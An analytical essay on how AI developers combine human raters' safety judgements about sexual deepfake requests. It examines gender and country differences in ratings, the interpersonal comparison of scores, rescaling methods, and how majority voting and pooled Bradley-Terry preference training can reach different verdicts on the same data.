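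The larger survey does not support the idea that people judge these harms more severely where they distrust the police. Confidence in the police was related to only four of the 16 harm ratings, and in those four, people with more confidence saw more harm. Confidence in the courts was linked to higher ratings much more consistently, in 14 of the 16. Distrust of other people in general predicted severe judgements better and was linked to 11 ratings. The interviews show how a lack of recourse can make a victim's situation worse, but they covered only 15 women from one country, so they cannot show how much it contributes to differences between countries.

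### Differences in safety ratings

The most direct evidence on the kind of ratings that developers use comes from *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026). Saakyan and colleagues searched for datasets of safety judgements that record both raters' demographic traits and where they come from. They found only eight, including the one from Jiang and colleagues, and none was specifically about sexual deepfakes.

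Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings even when the analysis already accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Across all eight datasets, accounting for the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 4.6% on average.

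A small average effect can still decide particular cases. The researchers also divided raters into four broader groups, based on whether their countries' values were more traditional or more secular and whether those countries put more weight on survival or on self-expression. They then looked for items that a majority in only one group would probably consider unsafe. One was a comment attacking the Catholic Church. All five raters from one group found it offensive, but none of the eight from another did.

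About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this test, so a developer who left out the wrong group would have classed them as safe. The estimate is rough because it falls to about 3% under a stricter standard of proof, and because a group needed only three raters to count. On the other hand, the method misses items on which two groups object and two do not.

Only two of the 66 items in Jiang and colleagues' data met the test. To find even those, Saakyan and colleagues had to count content as unsafe only if people found it at least "very upsetting", because under a looser definition all the items were unsafe. People in the eight countries ranked the harms quite differently but, as with men and women's views on making deepfakes, they mostly disagreed about how harmful something was and rarely about whether it was harmful at all.

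Saakyan and colleagues found that four fairly small language models did not reliably predict each group's judgements, which a model would need to do to replace raters from groups a developer has not recruited. Larger models may do better. Two of the four were more useful for flagging items likely to divide the groups, which a developer could then send to human raters.

### Who answers and in what language

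Differences in recruitment could explain some of the apparent differences between countries. Schoenebeck and colleagues used one commercial panel in most places, a different one in the United States, and word of mouth in Mongolia and the Caribbean. The median age was 21 in Mongolia and 44 in the United States, so any gap between those two countries may be partly due to age.

Online panels also over-represent wealthier and better-educated people, especially in poorer countries. Where a comparison was possible, panel participants supported gender equality more than respondents to the World Values Survey, whose interviewers go door to door. The panels may therefore understate how much opinion in more conservative countries differs from opinion elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues also recruited online, and accepted only people who had used Facebook in the previous month.

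Translation is a further difficulty. When Im and colleagues tested their questions, people found "sexual harm" and "physical harm" confusing in several languages, so the final version used "sexual harassment" and "personal safety" instead. The replacements do not mean quite the same thing, and "sexual harassment" may have different legal or everyday meanings in different places. This might help explain why Americans were more likely than people in some other countries to call the sharing of sexual photos sexual harassment, although they usually gave lower ratings for harm.

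People in different countries may use the numbers differently even with a perfect translation. Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest that answers could depend on how stoical people in a country tend to be, and they advise considerable caution in comparing any two countries. If Colombians tend to choose higher numbers than Americans for the same degree of concern, some of the gap between 3.98 and 2.79 does not reflect a difference in how much harm they see.

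## Whether severity scores can be compared between people

The same doubt arises within a single country. If a woman gives a sexual deepfake a severity of 4 out of 5 and a man gives it a 2, there are at least four possible reasons:

- She expects the image to do more damage, perhaps because she pictures a woman in it and he pictures a man.
- They expect the same damage, but she tends to choose higher numbers.
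- She knows something that he doesn't, such as what happened to a friend whose image circulated at work.
- They answered different questions. She may have rated the harm to the person depicted, while he rated how much the image would bother him.

If one rater scores a harm 4 and another scores it 2, the first may expect more harm, which is a reason for a model to refuse, or may just tend to choose high numbers, which is not. The raters may also have had different information or read the question differently, in which case the developer could give both of them the same facts and a clearer question. The scores are the same in all these cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which explanation applies.

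### Harm to self and harm to others

Some of that evidence comes from DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images that Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?*. They took 1,000 images and their prompts from an earlier project in which people had tried to provoke unsafe output, favouring images on which trained safety raters had disagreed. They then recruited similar numbers of men and women from three age groups and five ethnic groups. The main analysis covers 637 raters, who scored about 50 images each. The sexually explicit category contains 300 of the images, though the dataset isn't specifically about sexual deepfakes.

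Raters answered two questions on a five-point scale: "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55 for the first question and 0.52 for the second, where 0.5 means no difference. Rastogi and colleagues also simulated safety reviews that average five ratings per image. In each category (sexual, violent or biased), panels of women reliably flagged only 9 to 14 images that panels of men passed.

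In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) compared the average answers to the two questions, which they call harm to self and harm to others. Scores run from 0 to 4.

| | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Difference | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Changing the question removed more than half of the difference between the sexes. But the questions are vaguer than their labels. Someone might personally find an image harmful because of what it does to the person in it, and the question about others requires raters to predict other people's opinions. Neither question is directly about harm to the depicted person, which matters most with a sexual deepfake.

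Women might have given higher scores because many of the images showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways. To test this, Wang, Díaz and colleagues removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images. Women's scores still differed significantly from men's. The statistic they report, which compares how far apart each sex's two answers were, changed only from −0.155 to −0.140. This small change suggests that women were not reacting only to pictures of women, though the statistic doesn't directly measure how much higher their scores were on the remaining images.

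This result could reflect a habit of choosing higher numbers or greater concern about violence and prejudice. For sexual deepfakes, there is some evidence against the simplest version of the habit, in which women add a little to every score. In the survey by Brigham and colleagues, women distinguished more sharply than men between sexual and non-sexual videos, which would not happen if they only added a constant amount to each score. It could still happen if women tended to use more of the scale.

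The raters' written comments show that they also differed in their information and interpretations. For an image generated from a prompt about red paint on a sleeping man, some raters saw blood and others accepted that it was paint. Raters were told to concentrate on the image, but some judged the prompt as well. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain. With a deepfake request, one rater might similarly judge the user's intentions while another judges the picture.

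### Whether groups move up the scale at the same rate

If women gave high scores to anything doubtful, a 4 from a woman would tell a developer less than a 4 from a man. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested how well different groups' scores track the seriousness of an image, which they call responsiveness to severity. Nobody can observe an image's true severity, so they needed a reference. For DIVE, they used the verdicts of trained raters who had marked each image safe or unsafe under written guidelines. A responsive group meets two conditions:

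- P(unsafe | score = *s*) rises with *s*. Each step up the scale makes it more likely that the trained raters considered the image unsafe.
- P(score ≥ *s* | unsafe) ≥ P(score ≥ *s* | safe) for every *s*. The group gives high scores to unsafe images at least as often as to safe ones.

Mishra and colleagues turned each condition into a measure from 0 to 1 and combined the two. For sexual images, women scored 0.52 and men 0.51, and the sexes did not differ significantly for any type of image. Age made more difference, with raters aged 44 and over scoring 0.59 on sexual images and those aged 28 to 43 scoring 0.51.

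So women's higher scores do not seem to come from scoring indiscriminately. But a 3 from a woman may still not represent the same amount of harm as a 3 from a man, because two groups can sort images equally well while one uses higher numbers throughout.

The result also depends on whose judgements serve as the reference. Groups of Black raters were the least responsive when Mishra and colleagues used the other raters' judgements, but not when they used the trained raters' verdicts. If women recognised a harm that the guidelines left out, they would look less responsive as a result. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups of raters.

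### Inconsistent raters

Comparing two people's scores is even harder if one person's own scores are inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters averaged 13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. Inconsistency therefore pulls the average down, which a developer would miss by treating it as random noise that cancels out.

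The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which raters in the United States judged the harmfulness of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts by theme and calculated, for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores for one theme are as scattered as their scores for unrelated prompts. Dividing by the rater's own variance adjusts for people who use more of the scale. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests, and a careful rater who distinguishes between them will scatter their scores too. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore be good judgement, which makes the correlation harder to interpret.

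A more direct test compared the same person's scores for two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The test used only three pairs of prompts, so the percentage is a rough estimate.

Differences in consistency do not explain why women give higher scores. For the correlation to explain this, women would have to be more consistent than men. They were slightly less consistent, by 0.044 on the ratio above, though this difference could be due to chance.

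Consistency checks also miss differences in how people interpret a question if each person sticks to one interpretation. A woman who always rates harm to the depicted person and a man who always rates harm to viewers would both pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters and testing whether questions work the same way across groups.

### What adding scores requires

Even perfectly consistent scores can't simply be added up. An ordinal scale records only the order of a person's preferences, so the scores 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 1, 2 and 100. A cardinal scale, such as Celsius, also records the relative sizes of the gaps. The step from 10°C to 20°C is twice the step from 20°C to 25°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, which has a different zero point and smaller degrees.

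The zero and the unit are just as arbitrary for a person's preferences. If *W*ᵢ(*x*) is a cardinal measure of how good option *x* is according to person *i*, then *a*ᵢ*W*ᵢ(*x*) + *b*ᵢ describes that person equally well for any positive *a*ᵢ and any *b*ᵢ. Treating one person's score as larger than another's is an interpersonal comparison, which requires a common scale that neither person's preferences provide.

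The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out which comparisons different rules need. If a developer adds up preference strengths, compliance wins when

Σ *a*ᵢ [*W*ᵢ(comply) − *W*ᵢ(refuse)] > 0

The zero points *b*ᵢ have cancelled out, so people can place their zeros wherever they like, but the multipliers *a*ᵢ remain. If everyone has the same multiplier, it changes the size of the total but not its sign. If the multipliers differ, they act as weights, and as long as at least one person prefers each option, each verdict results from some choice of weights.

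The FINDING request shows how much this can matter. Thirty women at −6 and 20 at +1 give a total of −160. Fifteen men at −4 and 35 at +4 give +80. Taken at face value, the scores total −80, and the model refuses. If the developer multiplies every woman's score by *w*, the total becomes

−160*w* + 80

The model refuses if *w* is above one half and complies if *w* is below it. But for MAKING, women's scores and men's scores each lead to refusal on their own, so no weighting of the two could change the result.

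A majority vote uses only the direction of each person's preference, so it does not require comparing how strongly different people feel. Taking the median of people's grades does require comparing grades between people, even though it involves no adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that grades must mean the same thing to everyone, because otherwise an A from a lenient grader may express less approval than a B from a tough one.

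The pairwise choices that developers usually collect contain even less information than scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual goal as maximising raters' average reward, which would be straightforward if developers could observe how strongly each rater felt, but they see only comparisons. Theorists who study how far a training method can fall short of that goal therefore start by putting everyone's rewards on a normalised scale. This makes the problem tractable, but it assumes an answer to how one rater's strength of feeling compares with another's.

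Philosophers and economists disagree about how much comparison is possible or necessary. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) rejects the claim that social choice strictly requires comparisons of welfare, but argues that a broader version of that claim fits current theory well. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives a common scale for some combinations of people's preferences, which makes it meaningful to add them, but finds that other combinations can't be compared this way.

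In everyday life, people routinely compare how much something matters to different people. Few would doubt that a woman who fears losing her marriage over a fabricated video has more at stake than an idly curious user. Judging whether one rater's −6 outweighs another's +4 is much harder.

### Standardising and rescaling

Developers and researchers can try to put raters on a common scale by adjusting their scores. Standardising subtracts each rater's average *m*ᵢ and divides by that rater's standard deviation *s*ᵢ:

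*z* = (*x* − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

Range rescaling sets each rater's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1:

*r* = (*x* − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Economists call the practice of adding up preferences rescaled in this way relative utilitarianism. Suppose three people rate, from 0 to 10, the severity of an insult and of viewing, making and sharing a sexual deepfake, in that order:

| Rater | Original scores | Standardised | Rescaled by range |
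|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.3, −0.4, 0.4, 1.3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Man B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.3, −0.4, 0.4, 1.3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Man C | 2, 2, 8, 8 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Both methods make A's and B's scores identical. This is the right correction if B has the same view as A but avoids high numbers, but it removes a real difference if A's scores are twice as high because women really do suffer twice as much from these acts. We can't tell from the adjusted scores which is the case.

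C draws a single sharp line between viewing a deepfake and making one. Range rescaling makes that step count three times as much for C as for A, while standardising makes it count 2.2 times as much. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord object that range rescaling gives too much influence to anyone who sorts nearly all options into two classes. They tentatively favour giving everyone the same variance, which dividing by the standard deviation does. They develop the argument mainly for moral theories but consider it relevant to people too.

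Standardising also needs care when zero has a meaning, as in the test requests, where a negative score favours refusal. A rater who scores the four requests at −9, −6, −4 and −1 has an average of −5, and subtracting it turns −4 into +1 and −1 into +4. The rater wanted the model to refuse all four requests but now appears to favour complying with two. A developer can avoid this by dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average.

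Jiang and colleagues capped the largest 5% of answers in their survey of online harms, then used range rescaling. They set each respondent's lowest sum of money to zero and the highest to 550,000, the median of people's highest answers. Zero meant no harm, so people whose lowest answer was above zero presumably thought every item harmful, but rescaling still set their mildest item to zero. Because each person saw only half the list, two people with the same views could also get different scores if only one of them had seen the worst item.

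Because the method sets each respondent's mildest item to zero, a country's mildest item can have a high average only if many of its respondents ranked something else lower. The high starting point of India's severity curve may therefore reflect disagreement or careless answers among Indian respondents rather than a belief that mild harms are serious.

How much of the difference between raters these methods remove depends on what else the raters score. Suppose that, in the example above, A and B also both rate spam 0 and murder 10. Both sets of scores then run from 0 to 10, so range rescaling leaves A's ratings of the deepfake items twice as high as B's. Standardising also preserves much of the gap, giving 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B on sharing a deepfake. A developer who rescales using only sexual content assumes that it matters equally to everyone, whereas rescaling across a broad range of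 harms allows the scores to show that one group cares more about it than another.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also prefer to rescale across all the choices a person might face. They show that rescaling within each choice can lead to circular results, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Rescaling within each choice also prevents any decision from having higher stakes for one person than for another. However, rescaling across all choices is impractical because nobody can collect a rater's scores for everything.

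Whether the loss of real differences is a mistake depends on why the developer is rescaling. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three reasons. Someone might believe that people's preferences have equal ranges. They might accept that some people feel more strongly but think it unfair to give those people more influence. Or they might think there is no fact about who feels more strongly and only want a workable agreement.

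Fairness is a good reason to give raters equal influence if they represent the public, but a weaker one if they are providing evidence about harm to someone else. A developer who wants to know how badly a deepfake will hurt the person depicted should care about which raters are right, and equal influence could make the estimate worse. Another objection, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that treating everyone's extremes as equal would equate the satisfaction of a person content with cheap food and that of a person happy only with caviar. Similarly, a rater accustomed to abuse might have modest expectations and so understate what they suffer.

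Differences between raters may not follow a simple formula either. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's use of scales departed substantially from a model that only shifts and stretches scores. For example, someone might distinguish carefully among mild harms but give every serious one the top score, and no single multiplier would correct for that.

### Anchoring vignettes

Another approach is to ask everyone to rate the same short descriptions, known as anchoring vignettes, and learn from the answers how each person uses the scale. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed the method in 2004. In one of their examples, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same fictional citizens.

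To apply this method to severity, a survey might ask each rater to score a mild vignette about a stolen phone and a serious one about an unfair dismissal. The analyst then replaces each rater's score for a deepfake with its position relative to their vignette scores: below the phone, level with it, between the two, level with the dismissal, or above it.

Suppose the woman from the start of this section gives the stolen phone a 3, the dismissal a 5 and the deepfake a 4, while the man gives them 1, 3 and 2. Both place the deepfake between the two vignettes, so their disagreement seems to come from how they use the numbers. If the man had also given the phone a 3 and the dismissal a 5, his 2 would place the deepfake below the phone, and they would seem to disagree about how severe the deepfake is.

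This method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the deepfake, and that they see the vignettes as equally severe. Unlike standardising, it does not assume that they find harms in general equally severe, but the choice of vignette is crucial. If the vignette described the sharing of a genuine intimate photograph, women might well rate both it and the deepfake higher because they expect more harm from both. The method would then treat their higher rating of the photograph as a difference in how they use the scale, and subtract the same amount from their rating of the deepfake.

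Vignettes about theft or lost wages, with the consequences spelled out, seem safer. But to be sure that men and women judge those harms equally severe, a developer would already need a way to compare their scores.

### Willingness to pay

Money offers a unit that people share, and it has no upper limit. Economists often measure the strength of a preference by what someone would pay to satisfy it. The difficulty is that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Roughly,

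payment = strength of preference ÷ value of an extra dollar to that person

If the value of a dollar to someone is inversely proportional to their income, two people who feel equally strongly will offer the same share of their incomes. At 1%, someone earning $20,000 would pay $200 to prevent a deepfake, and someone earning $80,000 would pay $800. Adding up the payments counts the richer person four times as much. Where women earn less than men, or have no money of their own, the total would understate how severely they judge the harm. Dividing each payment by income corrects for this in the example, but only because the example assumes exactly how the value of money falls as income rises.

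Jiang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking what the poster and Facebook should pay, so respondents' own budgets did not limit their answers. But without a budget, nothing limited the amounts, and one fine was as high as 10¹⁷ dollars. They concluded that the raw amounts were not comparable between people or countries, so they rescaled them. Their method kept the advantage of an open-ended scale for comparing harms within one person's answers, but to compare answers between people, it assumed that everyone's range was equal.

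### How large a correction would change the verdict

A developer who can't establish the right multiplier can still work out how wrong the scores would have to be to change the outcome. On FINDING, the verdict changes only if women's scores should count less than half as much as men's. Range rescaling would have that effect if women's scores across all requests covered more than twice the range of men's.

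The DIVE ratings give little reason to expect so large a correction. Women's average score for harm to self was 27% higher than men's. Even if this difference came entirely from how women and men use the scale, multiplying women's scores by 0.79 would remove it. Applying the same multiplier to women's scores in FINDING would change the total from −80 to about −46, and the model would still refuse. This estimate is rough because DIVE's harm scale starts at zero, while the FINDING scores also include any value that raters see in complying.

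The error could also go the other way. Severe judgements tend to cluster near the top of a short scale. If women's scores do this, the scale understates the difference between the sexes, and women's scores should count for more than their face value.

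## Majority vote and pooled preference training

A developer who follows a majority rule doesn't have to decide whether a woman's −6 outweighs a man's +4. People defend majority rule mainly on the grounds that it treats everyone as an equal and tends to get the answer right. Standard preference training resembles a majority vote, but it can produce a different result from the same ratings.

### Equal standing

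The mathematician Kenneth May gave the argument from equality its standard form. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. In the set-up, which Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, summarises, each person counts as +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether they prefer one option, prefer the other or are indifferent. A rule turns the list of numbers into a single +1, −1 or 0. For a choice between complying and refusing, the conditions are:

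- Decisiveness: every possible set of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: if two raters swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every rater switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the vote is tied or compliance is ahead, and one rater moves towards compliance, then compliance wins.

A developer has most reason to reject neutrality. A mistaken refusal denies the user an image, but a mistaken compliance can leave a sexual image of the depicted person in circulation for years. The developer could therefore require two-thirds support before the model complies. The model would then refuse FINDING, which 55% of raters would allow, but comply with FICTION (70%) and PARODY (80%). Each rater's vote would carry the same weight as before.

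The anonymity condition in May's theorem gives equal standing only to people who vote, and the depicted person usually doesn't vote. The theorem also doesn't justify ignoring strength of feeling, because it assumes from the start that each rater's judgment is recorded only as +1, −1 or 0.

### Accuracy

The other defence goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published the first jury theorem in 1785. Jury theorems are mathematical results about how well groups make correct decisions (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021, *Jury Theorems*). Condorcet considered a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and almost certain to be right when the group is large enough.

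If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of 101 is right 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the verdict worse if most of them misunderstand the harm.

Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that an objectively correct option exists. How badly an image would hurt the person in it is at least partly a matter of fact. Whether a model should help someone find the image also depends on values, which people can disagree about even when they agree on the facts.

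Independence is doubtful too, because raters who read the same instructions or picture the same kind of victim will tend to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say this condition is notoriously violated and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. They also argue that independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. Voters' errors may be independent given their shared evidence, but if that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

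When independent raters differ in accuracy, the most accurate way to combine their votes is to give a rater who is right with probability *p* a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If women were right about this kind of harm 60% of the time and men 55%, a woman's vote should count 2.02 times as much as a man's. In FINDING, women favour refusal by 30 to 20 and men favour compliance by 35 to 15, so refusal wins if a woman's vote counts more than twice as much as a man's. This difference of five percentage points in accuracy would be just enough. No study has measured this accuracy, so it would be as arbitrary for a developer to assume that both sexes are right equally often as to assume that women are right more often.

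### What the raters are for

How much these defences matter depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgement, neither defence has much force. A majority vote can still filter out careless mistakes, but designers who disagree with the majority have no reason to follow it. If 55 of 100 raters allowed FINDING and the designers thought their policy prohibited it, they would conclude that the instructions needed revising.

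Coyne distinguishes two cases in which raters supply evidence. When the evidence is about an objective fact, such as whether an image would cause its subject serious distress, reasoning like Condorcet's can justify a yes-or-no majority verdict. When it is about what the community thinks, the developer should keep the percentage, because it is trying to measure the spread of opinion. Recording that 55% of people would allow FINDING is more informative than recording only that people would allow it.

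Equal standing matters most if the raters have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that a group can have such authority only if it is a random or representative sample, and probably only if the developer has agreed to give it that role. He describes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, particularly when people who lose one vote have other chances to win. The argument is weaker here because women who object to a model helping people find sexual deepfakes could lose every vote on the subject, and winning a vote about the length of answers would do little to make up for that.

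Coyne also warns that developers can use raters to shed responsibility. If a company selects raters who agree with its policy and then presents their verdict as the public's, the company's own decision appears to be one the public made.

### Verdicts on the four requests

Majority rule gives a clear answer to each test request, but some of the answers depend heavily on who the raters are.

| Request | Refuse–comply | Result | Change in the raters that would reverse it |
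|---|---|---|---|
| MAKING | 90–10 | Refuse | None, as long as men and women each vote as they do now |
| FINDING | 45–55 | Comply | Women make up more than two thirds |
| FICTION | 30–70 | Comply | More than half come from the country whose raters object |
| PARODY | 20–80 | Comply | The share who object rises from 20% to more than half |

The FINDING threshold follows from the shares that prefer refusal, which are 60% of women and 30% of men. If women make up a share *w* of the raters, the overall share for refusal is

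0.6*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.3*w*

This is more than one half only if *w* is more than two thirds. If the share of women is smaller, the model helps users find sexual deepfakes, even though no individual's opinion has changed.

More generally, if a share *f* of women and a smaller share *m* of men prefer refusal, refusal wins once women's share of the raters exceeds (0.5 − *m*) / (*f* − *m*). Suppose 58% of women and 48% of men preferred refusal, which is closer to the surveys on seeking out deepfakes. Refusal would then win unless at least four-fifths of the raters were men.

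Small panels are much less predictable. Three randomly chosen women with the views in FINDING would have a majority for refusal 65% of the time, and three randomly chosen men 22% of the time. A developer could have equal numbers of men and women overall and still get different verdicts on similar requests, depending on who rated each one.

FICTION shows the same problem with nationality. The objectors are 30% of the raters, but a developer that hired most of its raters in their country would train a model to refuse. Developers have had pools this concentrated. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reports that about half of OpenAI's raters at the time were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and suggests that low labour costs were the reason. This figure doesn't show how those raters would judge FICTION, but OpenAI probably did not choose them to represent its users' views on sexual fiction.

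"Representative" can also mean several things. Raters who match the adult population would be about half women and would allow FINDING. Raters who match the people shown in public sexual deepfakes would be mostly women and would probably refuse it. If the users who make such requests are mostly men, raters who match those users would allow it by a larger margin. A developer has to choose among these groups before any vote.

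### What pooled training learns

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into scores. If *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a rater chooses *x* is

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

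The formula makes sense for one person who sometimes hesitates. Developers usually apply it to choices from many people without telling the reward model who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. A reward model trained on FINDING sees that 55% of choices favour compliance, and cannot distinguish a divided population from a single person who can't quite decide. It fits a gap of

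log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

in favour of compliance. With only two options and raters who always choose the one they prefer, pooling therefore gives the higher score to the majority's choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of what this can miss. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but deprives a minority of information they need to afford college. The outcome depends on who gave feedback, as in FINDING, and would be the same no matter how much the information mattered to the minority.

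### More than two options

With three or more options, pooled training can contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks outputs by Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an output to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each output's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. An output's average predicted win rate rises with its score, so the output with the higher average win rate always has the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each output any score, so real training only approximates the result.

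Suppose raters compare three responses to FINDING: compliance, a refusal that explains the reason and offers help to anyone affected, and a bare refusal. As before, 55% prefer compliance to either refusal. Between the two refusals, 90% prefer the one with an explanation. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the results are:

| Response | Wins against each alternative | Average | Fitted score |
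|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | 45%, 90% | 67.5% | 0.36 |
| Compliance | 55%, 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 45%, 10% | 27.5% | −0.80 |

A majority prefers compliance to each of the other responses, but the explained refusal gets the highest score because it beats the bare refusal by such a wide margin. The fitted scores imply that 41% of raters would choose compliance over the explained refusal, but 55% would. If the starting model is equally likely to give each response, and the penalty β for drifting from it is 0.1, the trained model gives the explained refusal about 97% of the time.

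The opposite can happen just as easily. If the third response is a badly written compliant answer that loses to the good one by 90 to 10, the good compliant answer averages 72.5% and the explained refusal only 45%. Nobody has changed their mind about complying, so the result depends on which weak alternatives the developer happened to generate.

This also makes pooled training sensitive to near-duplicates. A language model can easily produce ten versions of the same refusal, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the number of versions can change the scores of unrelated responses. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others, though the developer then has to define how similar responses must be before their weight is reduced.

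Borda count has some appeal here because it tends to favour responses that few people strongly reject over ones that please a narrow majority. An explained refusal may be a reasonable compromise of this kind. But Borda count measures how many alternatives a response beats, not how strongly anyone feels about it. Critics also object that it can favour bland responses.

Developers who first reduce each set of ratings to the majority's choice end up with a different rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that training on these labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. In the first example, compliance wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. Both procedures are common, but on the same data this one trains the model to comply and the other trains it to refuse.

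Few developers think of pooled preference training as choosing a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that training objectives can act as voting rules even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Mishra (2023) noted that developers such as OpenAI did not report a voting rule in their system cards, the documents that describe a model at release, and proposed that they should.

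Borda count also gives raters a reason to misstate their preferences. In the first example, if all 55 supporters of compliance claimed to prefer the bare refusal to the explained one, the explained refusal's average would fall to at most 45%, and compliance would win. Dai and Fleisig consider such tactics a less pressing problem in preference training than in elections, because the number of possible outputs is so large. Paid raters who each see a few pairs would also find it hard to coordinate. The risk is greater if a developer collects ratings from the public on a controversial subject.

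### How noise carries strength of feeling

So far, we have assumed that raters always choose the option they prefer. Real raters hesitate and make mistakes, probably more often when they don't care much. As a result, the pooled choices contain some information about how strongly raters feel.

Suppose that a rater with score *u* in the test requests chooses compliance with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*bu*))

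This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to one person, where *b* describes how reliably raters choose the option they prefer, given the strength of their preference. At *b* = 0.5, a woman at +1 on FINDING chooses compliance 62% of the time, a man at +4 chooses it 88% of the time, and a woman at −6 chooses it 5% of the time. Raters with weak preferences choose against them more often, so more of their votes cancel out.

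The reward model is trained on the average support for compliance across all 100 raters. The last two columns apply the formula for the ideal result of training to a starting model that is equally likely to comply or refuse.

| How sharply raters choose | Support for compliance | How often the model complies, β = 0.1 | How often the model complies, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5 | 46.5% | 20% | Almost never |
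| *b* = 1 | 49.3% | 43% | 7% |
| *b* = 2 | 52.6% | 74% | Almost always |
| No noise | 55.0% | 88% | Almost always |

When *b* is small, the formula is close to a straight line:

1 / (1 + exp(−*bu*)) ≈ 1/2 + *bu*/4

Average support is then about one half plus *b*/4 times the average score. On FINDING the average score is −0.8, so the model learns to refuse, as it would if the developer had added up the scores. When *b* is large, nearly everyone with a negative score chooses refusal and nearly everyone with a positive score chooses compliance, so pooling approximates a majority vote. On FINDING, the result changes from refusal to compliance at a *b* of about 1.15.

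FICTION is less sensitive to noise. Its scores also have a negative sum, but the model would learn to refuse only if raters were very inconsistent, with *b* below about 0.23. At that level, a rater at +3 would choose refusal a third of the time. The verdicts for MAKING and PARODY don't change with any amount of noise.

This is an odd way to take account of strong feelings, because the developer doesn't deliberately choose the amount of noise. Clearer instructions, better pay or longer breaks might make raters more consistent. On FINDING, these improvements could turn a refusal into compliance without changing anyone's opinion.

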